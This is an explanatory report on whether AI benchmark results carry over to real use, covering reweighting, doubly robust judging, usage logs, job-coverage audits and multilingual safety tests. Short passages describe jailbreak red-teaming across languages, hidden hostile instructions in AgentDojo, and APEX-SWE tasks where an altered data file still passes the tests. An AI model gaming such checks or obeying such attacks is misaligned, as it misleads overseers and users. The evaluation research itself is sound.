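Research on people suggests that this condition often fails. Jin and colleagues analysed 680 studies in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated social science experiments, trying to follow the same procedures. They tried to predict the result at one site from the result at another by adjusting for participants' age, gender, education, income and politics. The true results fell outside the prediction intervals too often, so these characteristics did not account for all the differences between sites. On a standardised scale,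 however, the unexplained difference was often smaller than the difference in the measured characteristics, so an evaluator might use the measured difference to put a limit on the unexplained one. This may not work as well for AI evaluations, because benchmark makers and chatbot users are not trying to match each other as these laboratories were.

Sometimes the test does not record the outcome that matters. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a trial of medical chatbots. Models named the right condition in 95% of cases when doctors wrote complete descriptions, 83% with single messages written by patients, and 64% with conversations of several turns. People who used the models named it in only 34%. The 31-point drop from 95% to 64% came from the inputs, which better test data could imitate. The researchers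 attribute the remaining 30 points to what happened outside the text, such as whether people followed the advice. Reweighting the prompts cannot recover that loss. The split is rough, and the researchers do not expect the same numbers elsewhere.

### Doubly robust estimation

For qualities such as helpfulness, a score comes from human ratings, which are expensive. The raters may also differ from the users, and some skip the most upsetting items. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, deal with this by combining reweighting with a model that predicts human ratings. One of the predictor's inputs is a score from a language model that they have told to rate as a person of a certain age, background or expertise would. Their estimate has two parts:

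average prediction over a sample of use + weighted average of (human rating − prediction) over the rated test items

In the chatbot example, suppose that the predictor is right about English but predicts a failure rate of 5% in other languages, where human raters find 8%. Its average predicted failure rate over use is 3%. On the test, its predictions are 3 points too low for 10% of the items, each with a weight of 5, so the second part adds 0.1 × 5 × 3 = 1.5 points and brings the estimate to the correct 4.5%. If the predictor is perfect and the weights are wrong, the weights multiply errors of zero, so the estimate is still correct. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it works if either the weights or the predictor is good enough. If both are wrong, and the weight is 3 instead of 5, the estimate is 3.9%, which is still closer to the correct rate than the predictor's 3%.

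The second part matters a great deal with text, because it is hard to estimate how much more common a given message is in use than in a test. Guerdan and colleagues deliberately created mismatches in data from real conversations. On one dataset, with helpfulness scored from 1 to 100 and a language model standing in for the human raters, plain reweighting missed the true average by 25 points, compared with 1.3 points for no correction and 0.5 for the doubly robust estimate. The doubly robust estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true average 93% of the time, compared with 66% for the best earlier method. On a second dataset, with human ratings, these figures were 86% and 40%.

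The method still requires h to be the same in the test and in use, and it also needs a sample of use. It can't reliably fill in a missing kind of case, because nobody has rated such cases and the predictor's mistakes on them therefore can't be corrected.

### Why P is undefined for a general-purpose model

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot holds the records of its conversations, so outside evaluators usually have to guess at P. Developers do not see all of P either. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), an OpenAI study that tests forecasts against later use, uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations but excludes any with attached files.

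Even a complete record describes how people used the previous model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Those randomly assigned the newer DALL-E 3 got closer to the picture than those assigned DALL-E 2. Running the old model's prompts on the new model produced only about half of this improvement. The other half came from people writing different prompts once they saw what the new model could do. An evaluator who had only the old prompts would therefore have underestimated the new model. This was a 2023 experiment with images, but people can adapt to a better chatbot in the same way.

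P also depends on the model's own answers. In a conversation, the input at the third turn includes what the model wrote at the first and second, so two models with the same users will face different inputs. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving five models the full instructions for 627 tasks at once, then revealing the same instructions over several turns. Models that did better when given everything at once did not necessarily hold up better in conversation.

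The researchers then replayed the conversations with the same user messages, replacing the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale. But among 237 conversations selected because the model had done worse than with full instructions, 63.7% had at least one reply whose removal improved the result. Some of these improvements may be due to chance, since rerunning the same conversation can change the outcome, although a check on one model found a benefit beyond chance. The experiment also kept the user's messages fixed, whereas real users would have reacted to different replies.

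Test builders can avoid the problem by giving every model the same conversation history, but then Q contains replies that the tested model would not have written. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models use software tools in conversation, warns that a flawless history can inflate scores on later turns, because the model can copy from it. Such a test may still be enough for a buyer choosing between two models, but it is not enough for someone who needs to know the failure rate itself. In *TurnWise* (2026), earlier replies from a weaker model changed the scores but usually left the ranking intact.

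All this supports Mukundan and colleagues' point that writing down "half English, half other languages" does not show that use will follow it. Where nobody can justify a single distribution, they suggest testing scenarios and analysing a range of plausible settings, which support narrower claims. The evaluator of the invented chatbot could report a failure rate between 3.1% and 5.9% if English makes up 30% to 70% of use, which is easier to defend than a single figure.

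### From the benchmark to the workplace

Companies usually need a test result to hold for a different system and outcome, as well as for other inputs. A law firm, for example, might reason that because a model scores well on legal questions, a research tool built on it will write good memos, and that lawyers will catch the remaining mistakes. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls an extension from observed to unobserved cases projectible if the evidence justifies it. He argues that a chain of extensions can fail even when each one is projectible on its own.

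One way is that the studies leave a step untested. In an example from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant documents, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a tool's drafts. Both results could be true even if a fifth of the final memos omit a decisive court case. The benchmark supplied the documents, so it did not test whether the tool could find them. The study of lawyers counted only invented citations, not omitted cases.

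Links can also give a wrong prediction when each one starts from the outcome the previous one measured. Suppose system A makes mistakes in 10 of 100 drafts and system B in 40, and lawyers catch 90% of the mistakes overall. Multiplying the rates predicts that 1 bad memo from A and 4 from B will get through. But if all of B's mistakes are invented citations that any lawyer would notice, and half of A's are omissions that lawyers miss, then lawyers catch all 40 of B's mistakes and 5 of A's 10. The overall catch rate is still 90% (45 of 50), but 5 bad memos from A get through and none from B. The example illustrates the condition Reynolds derives, that the overall catch rate is safe to use only if, once the quality of the draft is known, the benchmark score gives no further information about whether review will succeed.

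The firm can avoid the chain by sampling its own requests and checking the finished memos. Reynolds points out that this replaces the benchmark evidence instead of confirming it, because a study of one system can't show whether benchmark scores predict memo quality. The sample comes from the firm's own P, so it needs no weights. It provides little evidence about other firms, or about the same firm after an update to the tool.

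### What "sufficiently representative" could mean

Q does not have to equal P for the test average to predict the rate in use. In the invented example, with no missing kinds, the gap between the two rates is the difference in shares (40 points) times the difference in failure rates (7 points), or 2.8 points. If the model failed equally often in every language, the 90/10 test would predict the rate in use exactly. Whether a dataset is representative enough therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and an update that improved only the English answers could make the same dataset a worse guide to use.

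A test can give a more precise estimate if it includes more questions where results vary more, even though its mix of questions then no longer matches use. With 500 questions in English and 500 in other languages, the margin of error on the 4.5% would be about 1.3 points. With roughly 270 in English and 730 in other languages, and weights to correct the balance, it would be about 1.1 points.

Under a better reading, the evaluator states how large an error the decision can tolerate, then shows that sampling error, missing kinds of case, uncertainty about P and differences in h together stay within it. For example, if missing kinds of case may add no more than one percentage point to the range, they can make up at most 1% of use. Meeting that limit is demanding but possible for the maker of the hiring tool, who can ask employers for records of applications. The developer of a general-purpose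 model would have to name a particular use, such as last month's conversations in one product, and the result would apply only to that use.

A low average failure rate can also hide a group that the model serves badly. In the example, the overall rate is 4.5%, but people who write in other languages face a rate of 8%. Article 10 has a requirement about the people on whom a system is used, so it is reasonable to ask for enough cases from each group to measure its rate separately. With the example's 100 other-language questions, the 8% estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is probably too wide for a hiring decision.

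The developer doesn't have to know every customer's P if it publishes failure rates for each kind of case. A company with 90% of its use in other languages could then combine the 1% and 8% into its own forecast of 7.3%, if its questions resemble those in the test. It couldn't do this with the overall 1.7% alone. Reynolds similarly argues for keeping results for individual items, and cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the typical comparison, the average score moved by less than 1 percentage point, while scores on individual items moved by nearly 7 points on average, up for some and down for others. The stable average would mislead a company whose work resembles the items that got worse.

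## Comparing benchmark tasks with records of what people use models for

To reweight benchmark results to match actual use, an evaluator needs to know how often people bring each kind of task to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have records of what people use ChatGPT and Claude for, and publish summaries of them. Other researchers have compared the contents of benchmarks with lists of what people do at work, or with what users need from a conversation.

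### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude to do

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, randomly sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. No researcher read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. To check the classifier, the researchers compared its labels with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to share them. The table shows the broad topics in July 2025.

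| Topic | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | Planning a workout for one person's fitness level |
| Writing | 24% | Making an email more formal |
| Seeking information | 24% | Looking up a marathon's qualifying times |
| Multimedia | 7% | Creating an image |
| Technical help | 5% | Debugging code |
| Everything else | about 11% | Greetings, role play, unclear messages |

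Over the whole period, 10.2% of messages were requests for tutoring or teaching and 4.2% concerned programming. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they supplied. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

These shares change quickly. Writing fell from 36% to 24% in a year, while multimedia rose from 2% to 7%, spiking when ChatGPT gained new image features. Technical help fell from 12% to 5%. The researchers suggest that programmers may have moved to coding tools that use the same models through the API, which lets other software call a model directly.

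The sample excludes that traffic, along with business and education accounts, deleted conversations, logged-out users, people who opted out of sharing their messages for training, and anyone who gave an age under 18. It therefore can't show how often schoolchildren ask for help with homework, although tutoring is one of the largest uses among adults. OpenAI's newer *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but covers only accounts that individuals manage and excludes Codex, the company's programming agent. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

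In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sorted Claude conversations into more than 30 categories by what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for longer tasks, but not the programming agent Claude Code or the API, which Anthropic counts separately. Anthropic also says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

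The mix of uses recorded also depends on when conversations are sampled. Personal use of Claude rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each relied on a single week.

One company's usage figures could badly misrepresent how people use chatbots in general. Chatterji and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programming accounted for 33% of work-related Claude conversations, about eight times its share of ChatGPT messages. The difference is partly because the two products have different users and partly because the Claude study counted only conversations that might be part of someone's job.

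### Benchmarks and jobs

Most studies that map benchmarks to human activity use O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks people do in them. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) sampled about 10,000 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks for *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They used GPT-5 to match each sampled task to the job families and work activities it involved. Two people checked 90 of the matches, with agreement of about 90%.

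The benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the matched examples and legal work for 0.3%, although the researchers classified 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks as digital. They attribute the imbalance largely to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to specify and a computer can check the results.

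Coverage looks much better by a looser measure. Wang and colleagues' benchmarks included at least one task from 35 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities, such as getting information or coordinating other people's work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) mapped ten times as many public benchmarks (452) to the same activities but found coverage of only 24. The other 17 are physical or managerial. The two studies used different benchmarks and different rules for what counts as coverage. Wang and colleagues needed only one matching task, while the financial study assigned whole benchmarks to activities.

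Even the stricter count overstates how well benchmarks cover some work activities. The 21 benchmarks listed under "Assisting and Caring for Others" include many versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. One of the two under "Developing Objectives and Strategies" is the American bar exam. A nurse or a manager may need some of the knowledge in these exams, but a good score is weak evidence that a model can comfort a patient or plan a budget.

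A model can also score highly on questions that cover only a small part of a job. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on business cases. The three models averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the 114 questions relevant to economists, but those questions adequately covered only two of the ten work activities relevant to economists. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) instead designed tasks around skills that many occupations share, and reports that the tasks cover between 70.1% and 95.2% of employment, depending on the skill. In this sense, a spreadsheet task can cover both accountants and laboratory managers without resembling the spreadsheets either uses.

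All these studies compare benchmarks with jobs rather than with how people use models. Bricklaying accounts for a larger share of jobs than of chatbot conversations, and most ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work. A heavy focus on programming is a serious fault in a test for a general chatbot, but hardly a fault in one for Claude Code, which is a programming tool.

Tutoring accounts for about 10% of messages in the ChatGPT figures. If a developer's benchmarks contain no tutoring, the overall failure rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, unless the developer has reason to think that the model does about as well at tutoring as at the tested tasks.

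### What a user needs besides a correct answer

People who use a chatbot also ask follow-up questions, correct misunderstandings and decide whether to believe the answer. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues audited how far benchmarks score these parts of a conversation. They chose ten influential benchmarks of alignment (roughly, whether a model does what people want) and, as a control, JudgeBench, which tests models that grade other models.

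Their coding scheme has eight dimensions. It asks whether a benchmark measures how well a model:

- clarifies vague requests
- lets the user steer how it reaches an answer
- helps the user check the answer
- keeps track of earlier turns
- establishes a shared understanding
- shares the work of repairing misunderstandings
- adapts to the particular user
- works within a realistic workflow.

Two trained coders from outside the research team scored each benchmark 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (explicitly measured) on each dimension, and had to support every score above 0 with a quotation from the benchmark's paper. They agreed on 92% of the scores.

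All 11 benchmarks, including HELM and MMLU-Pro, scored 0 on helping the user check the answer, for example by citing sources or saying how uncertain the model is. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that serve customers under a company's rules, scored above 0 on steering, with a score of 1. Four benchmarks were designed around interaction, but they covered different parts of it. Only CURATe explicitly measured adaptation to the user, and only Common Ground explicitly measured the repair of misunderstandings.

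The researchers accept that their scheme comes from the study of human–computer interaction and that another tradition would have found other gaps. The coders worked from papers and official documentation and credited a benchmark only for what it scored, so a 0 doesn't mean the test items never raise the issue. The audit also doesn't show how often users need the missing kinds of help.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the omission matters. The researchers ran three models with different instructions and had coders rate 180 transcripts on the same scale. An instruction to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on that dimension from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. With the same instruction, GPT-4o, a much older model, stayed at 0.33. A company therefore can't assume that an instruction in its product will make up for what the benchmarks don't test.

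In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) did a smaller audit of seven benchmarks, most of them for agents. They rated each benchmark's coverage of eight dimensions as primary, partial or minimal. Five dimensions concerned abilities and failures, such as tool use and hallucination, and three concerned the deployment context: operational constraints, social context and the risk attached to a failure. No benchmark had primary coverage of any of these three. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs from real software projects, and AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, partly covered operational constraints. All seven had only minimal coverage of social context. This audit is weaker evidence than the other one because the ratings are the researchers' own qualitative judgements, with no measure of agreement between coders.

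### Building a test from logged prompts

Test builders can take tasks from real conversations instead of guessing what people ask. WildBench, the best-known example, uses challenging requests selected from more than a million logged conversations between people and chatbots. Some requests include several earlier turns. The tested model writes the next reply, and a language model grades it against a checklist for that task.

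Selecting for difficulty removes easy requests, so the score measures performance on hard ones and can't be read as a model's failure rate in everyday use. Grading a single reply leaves out the rest of the conversation, including any chance for the user to object and the model to recover. Although WildBench's tasks come from real user conversations, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave it only partial credit for keeping track of earlier turns and for realistic workflow, and 0 on the other six dimensions.

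They found the same loss in Arena-Hard, whose builders filtered prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write their own prompts and vote for the better of two replies. Chatbot Arena received partial credit on four dimensions, but Arena-Hard received it only for realistic workflow.

Filters that remove greetings and popular test questions probably make the data more like ordinary use. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes cast between April and July 2025 on Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena. More than 1,000 of the prompts were simple greetings such as "hi there", and visitors still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. Another 205 were versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", a popular way to test a model.

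But deleting repeated questions from a benchmark can hide how often people need something. If 10,000 people ask about the same tax deadline, a wrong answer affects all of them, but the question counts only once after deduplication. Others can restore the right weight only if the builder records how many copies each item replaced.

Filtering the LMArena prompts cannot add prompts from people who never visited the site. About 30% of the LMArena prompts concerned software and AI, while 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming. To match ChatGPT, each software and AI prompt should count for roughly a seventh of its present weight, although the two studies defined their categories differently. Jung and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed from topic to topic, so the weights can affect which model a company buys.

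### Asking practitioners for tasks

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, starts from occupations instead of chat logs. Practitioners in 44 occupations supply tasks like those they do at work, and a human expert completes each one, for example by producing a document or spreadsheet. The model does the same task, and experts compare the two results. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the model's work at least as good as the human's. The public part has 220 tasks, five for each occupation. Of the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues mapped, none covered more job families or work activities than GDPval.

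This method excludes anything that doesn't end in a digital product an expert can judge without further context. A lawyer's contract can be included, but the phone call in which the client explained what the contract was for is much harder to include. Because the method starts from occupations, it also excludes personal use, such as the workout plans and relationship advice in the ChatGPT records.

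Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, closely examine one GDPval task, in which the model plays a manager of US federal grants and has to produce a tool for assessing an applicant's risk. In a real office, someone would have to approve the tool and file a record of it, but the task stops before that. Hua and colleagues don't count this as a defect, because GDPval isn't presented as a test of those steps. They do find a defect in the task's public 54-point rubric, which has no item checking whether the tool works for every type of applicant, as the instructions require. An expert comparing two finished tools might notice if one didn't work for some applicants, but a machine applying the rubric would miss it.

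They found a more serious case in APEX-SWE, a set of software tasks modelled on commercially valuable work. One task is to write a script that uploads a file of users to cloud storage. The researchers wrote three faulty scripts, including one that uploaded five invented users and one that scrambled every email address. All three passed the benchmark's six tests. One added check comparing the uploaded data with the original file caught them all. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, a model could alter the source data and still pass. The task was close to real work, but its tests didn't check whether the right data arrived, which is what an employer would care about most.

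### Same topic, different task

Records of use have their own limits as a standard for benchmarks, because they mostly give topics or types of output, and two tasks on the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty, tools and stakes. In Anthropic's June report, for example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange between the user and Claude, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. A benchmark that asks for a blog post in one prompt therefore resembles the typical Claude Code session but not the typical chat or Cowork conversation, even though the topic is the same.

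Usage categories also don't separate high-stakes questions from low-stakes ones. OpenAI's classifier has one category for health, fitness, beauty and self-care, which would include questions about both pimples and chest pain. An evaluator could give this category its correct share of a test and still use only skincare questions.

Outsiders can't easily see what the messages in each category are like, because the companies publish totals and, for good reasons, keep the messages private. A benchmark builder can therefore copy the published mix of topics without knowing whether the test items are as vague, long or badly spelled as the real messages. In the reweighting formula, the published shares help with P but don't show whether h is the same in the test and in use.

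A log also contains only what people have thought of trying. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who had used ChatGPT for six months had tried twice as many distinct kinds of task as they had in their first weeks. New features also change the mix. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) calls multimedia the fastest-growing use worldwide, at 7.8% of messages after the release of a new image generator in April 2026. If people asked an early model for legal advice, got a poor answer and gave up, the log would contain few later requests for it. A benchmark that copied the log would then give legal advice little weight, even if a newer model had become good enough at it to make testing worthwhile.

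### Whether a benchmark has to resemble use

A benchmark may be useful even if nobody uses models for its tasks, as long as its scores predict something people care about. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes a developer who changes the training data and sees the model's MMLU score drop by 20 points. The developer learns that something has broken, whether or not users send multiple-choice questions. For this purpose, the change in the score matters more than its level, and a fixed, artificial test may work better than a sample of real messages that changes every month.

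El Filali and Bedar are much stricter about benchmarks that people use to judge how useful a model is. They criticise tests such as sorting sentences into 19 kinds of sentiment, which few people need to do, and praise SWE-bench because fixing bugs is part of a programmer's normal day. Wang and colleagues criticise programming benchmarks but acknowledge that people use software in nearly every field, so a model that writes it well could speed up other kinds of work.

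Developers could test whether a programming score predicts how well a model helps an accountant. They would need programming scores for several models and a measure of how each performed in accounting firms, such as the share of its reports that needed correction. They would then check whether the relationship held for a model they had not used to find it. Companies already collect some data on outcomes, but Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals. A task can count as completed even if the accountant accepted a wrong figure without noticing.

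Coverage audits can't show whether benchmark scores predict performance on tasks the benchmarks leave out, because the audits don't measure how well models perform. Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.3% for legal work shows that agent benchmarks provide very little direct evidence about lawyers' tasks, but not whether a model's programming score would have predicted its performance on them. A developer who relies on that prediction should have to provide evidence for it, since two abilities can improve together for several generations of models and then diverge when a company trains specifically for one of them.

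## Running the same tests across languages and countries

Some gaps in a benchmark, such as language, are easy to measure. If researchers give a model the same questions in English and in Telugu, any consistent difference in scores comes from the language or the translation. But a test can also rely on facts and laws that don't apply where the model is used, and its scoring can follow foreign norms about what is harmful or polite.

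### What translation leaves unchanged

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which government institutes translated safety prompts from English into nine other languages. Canada's institute machine-translated the Cantonese set, then corrected it heavily because the output kept switching to Mandarin.

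One prompt, meant to catch models that help users infringe copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The corrected prompt was in good Hong Kong Cantonese, but the institute was judging the replies for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright in Eliot's work expired on 1 January 2016, 50 years after his death. The prompt therefore no longer tested what its author intended. The English original has the same fault in Toronto, but not in London, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death.

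The legal error also affects how graders judge harm. Under the exercise's criteria, an acceptable reply must not enable infringement, so a grader who assumed the poem was in copyright would fail a model for helping with something lawful. Translating the prompt also doesn't help graders recognise a polite refusal. In Cantonese, the models sometimes declined by describing a legal alternative or advising the user against the plan, without saying that they refused. Fixing the item for Canada would require choosing a work still in copyright there and rewriting the grading instructions.

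Local law can also make a reply more dangerous. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives the example of a country with few controls on biological materials, where a reply that would be low-risk elsewhere might be of real help to an attacker.

### Translated knowledge tests and local ones

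For years, researchers usually tested a model's knowledge in another language by translating MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Global-MMLU, which covers 42 languages, labels the questions that depend on knowledge of a particular culture. INCLUDE instead collected questions from local exams in 44 languages.

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined whether the translated exam leads to the same conclusions as locally written tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They ran 29 models on both kinds of test and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of model pairs that the two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1.

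Translated MMLU agreed best with a set of Swedish university entrance and professional exams, with a tau of 0.89. Nearly 95% of pairs of models were in the same order on both tests, and the same five models came top. For questions about Swedish people and events, tau was 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs were in the opposite order. Local content doesn't fully explain the difference, because a quiz on Norwegian culture and current affairs still had a tau of 0.85. The Swedish facts test was the only one without multiple-choice answers, so the format may be partly responsible.

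Strong models do well on most tests, so rankings can agree even if the translated exam adds little information. To check this, the researchers predicted each local score from the model's size and its reading ability in the language, then added its translated MMLU score. The MMLU score clearly improved the prediction in four of seven comparisons, improved it less reliably in two, and made no significant difference for the Swedish facts. A Swedish company could therefore use translated MMLU to help choose a model for exam-style questions, but it would need a local test for a service that answers questions about Sweden. Tau compares only rankings, so even a perfect tau would not show how many answers were wrong.

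*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives error rates for more recent models. Native speakers used local sources to write 1,064 questions in 11 languages, each with one short answer. The 21 models ranked very differently on these questions than on SimpleQA, an English test of short factual questions. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Correct | No definite answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
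| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.1% | 3.4% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.5% | 4.1% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest correct answers of the six and the fewest wrong ones. Someone who wants to know how to behave at a Thai funeral might prefer no answer to a wrong one, so the best model depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The percentages don't estimate error rates in ordinary use, because the researchers checked the questions against commercial models and reconsidered the ones that were easy for those models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top scorer, also graded the answers, but it only had to compare them with a stored answer, which left less room for bias towards its own answers than judging their quality would have.

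### The same question in two languages

Locally written tests contain different questions in each language, so they can't separate the effect of language from the difficulty of the questions. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested about 80 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same questions in English and a local language, covering 13 local languages in total. Some questions were culturally neutral ones from Global-MMLU, and others came from regional tests and required local knowledge.

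To compare the results, they used a standard model from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

They gave each AI model a separate ability estimate for each language and type of question. They assumed that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty, so they treated any gap in a model's performance between two languages as a difference in ability.

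On neutral questions, every model charted did better in English than in the local language in all 13 comparisons, with an average gap of 0.79. With a gap of that size, a model that has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English has a 31% chance in the local language. That chance is 41% with the average gap for French and 23% with the average gap for Telugu and Nepali.

On local questions, models did better in some local languages than in English and worse in others. A question with a 50% chance of being answered correctly in English had, on average, a 62% chance in Chinese and about 60% in French, but only 43% in Telugu and Nepali. So a Parisian asking about French institutions would probably do better in French, while someone in Kathmandu asking about Nepal might do slightly better in English.

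Zhang and colleagues subtract the gap on neutral questions from the gap on local ones to remove the effect of general language ability. The remainder favours the local language in 98% of cases. They infer that models access local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that the models' weaker command of that language often hides this. However, the neutral questions were originally written in English and the local ones in the local language. If translation makes questions even slightly harder, each language has an advantage on the questions originally written in it, and the subtraction counts this advantage as better access to knowledge. Native speakers checked the English translations of the local questions, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

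### Safety exercises in several languages

The joint exercise on chat replies was followed by one on agents, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The multilingual part of the agent exercise tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. Singapore also organised a regional red-teaming exercise on cultural bias in late 2024, and IMDA, the country's media and technology authority, reported the results in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025).

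| | Chat replies | Agents | Cultural bias (in-person round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Thai, Vietnamese |
| Material | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | Prompts written by 54 experts, who flagged 2,209 replies |
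| Models | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two, unnamed | Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya, SEA-LION |
| Who judged | A language model and human annotators | Two language models and human annotators | Human annotators |
| Main result | 85.1% and 73.7% of replies acceptable | About 46% and 23% of tasks passed | 1,335 flagged replies confirmed as biased |
| Judge–human disagreement | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% and 23–41% | No automated judge |

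In the chat exercise, results in the other languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The models did worst on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of them. But English was not always the safest language. On privacy, its acceptability rate was about 8 percentage points below that of the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

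A model can also pass by misunderstanding the prompt. One French prompt told the model never to discuss space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model decoded it as a question about the largest country in the world. This was acceptable under the criteria because the model had not broken the rule. A model better at decoding might have failed, so a better grasp of a language could lower a safety score.

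The results for agents showed no consistent pattern. Agents did slightly better in English overall, but only because of one of the two models. With 156 tasks, the margin of error on a single pass rate is about 8 percentage points, and translation added further noise. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the agent's software tool, the tool could fail. For some harmless tasks, this failure counted against the agent. The pass rates therefore partly reflect whether the translations of tasks and tools matched.

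### How far automated judges agree with people

In the chat exercise, the automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Kiswahili, the figure was 5% or less. The judge's most common error was to accept a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained how to store the hair and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the reply because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it.

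A judge that wrongly accepts more bad replies in one language than in another can hide a real difference between the languages. Suppose 85 of 100 English replies and 72 of 100 Japanese replies are acceptable. If the judge wrongly accepts 13 of the bad Japanese replies and makes no other errors, both languages will score 85%.

Some of the judge's mistakes depend on manners or names. Farsi refusals often start with an explanation because a blunt "no" can seem rude. The judge missed refusals that did not come at the beginning. It also marked a Farsi ballad about a gunslinger with an Afghan name as unacceptable for endorsing illegal weapons, but was more lenient with an English version whose hero was called Caleb.

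The disagreement rates are not fully comparable across languages. Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language whose test set included them, but the Farsi and Cantonese sets had none. The French team reports 97% agreement on whether replies were acceptable, so much of the French disagreement was probably about whether a reply counted as a refusal.

Disagreement was higher overall in the agent exercise than in the chat exercise, and tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had been among the languages with the least disagreement on chat, so a judge that is reliable on chat replies still needs checking on agents. Part of the increase may come from a better procedure. After feedback on the chat exercise, the organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators.

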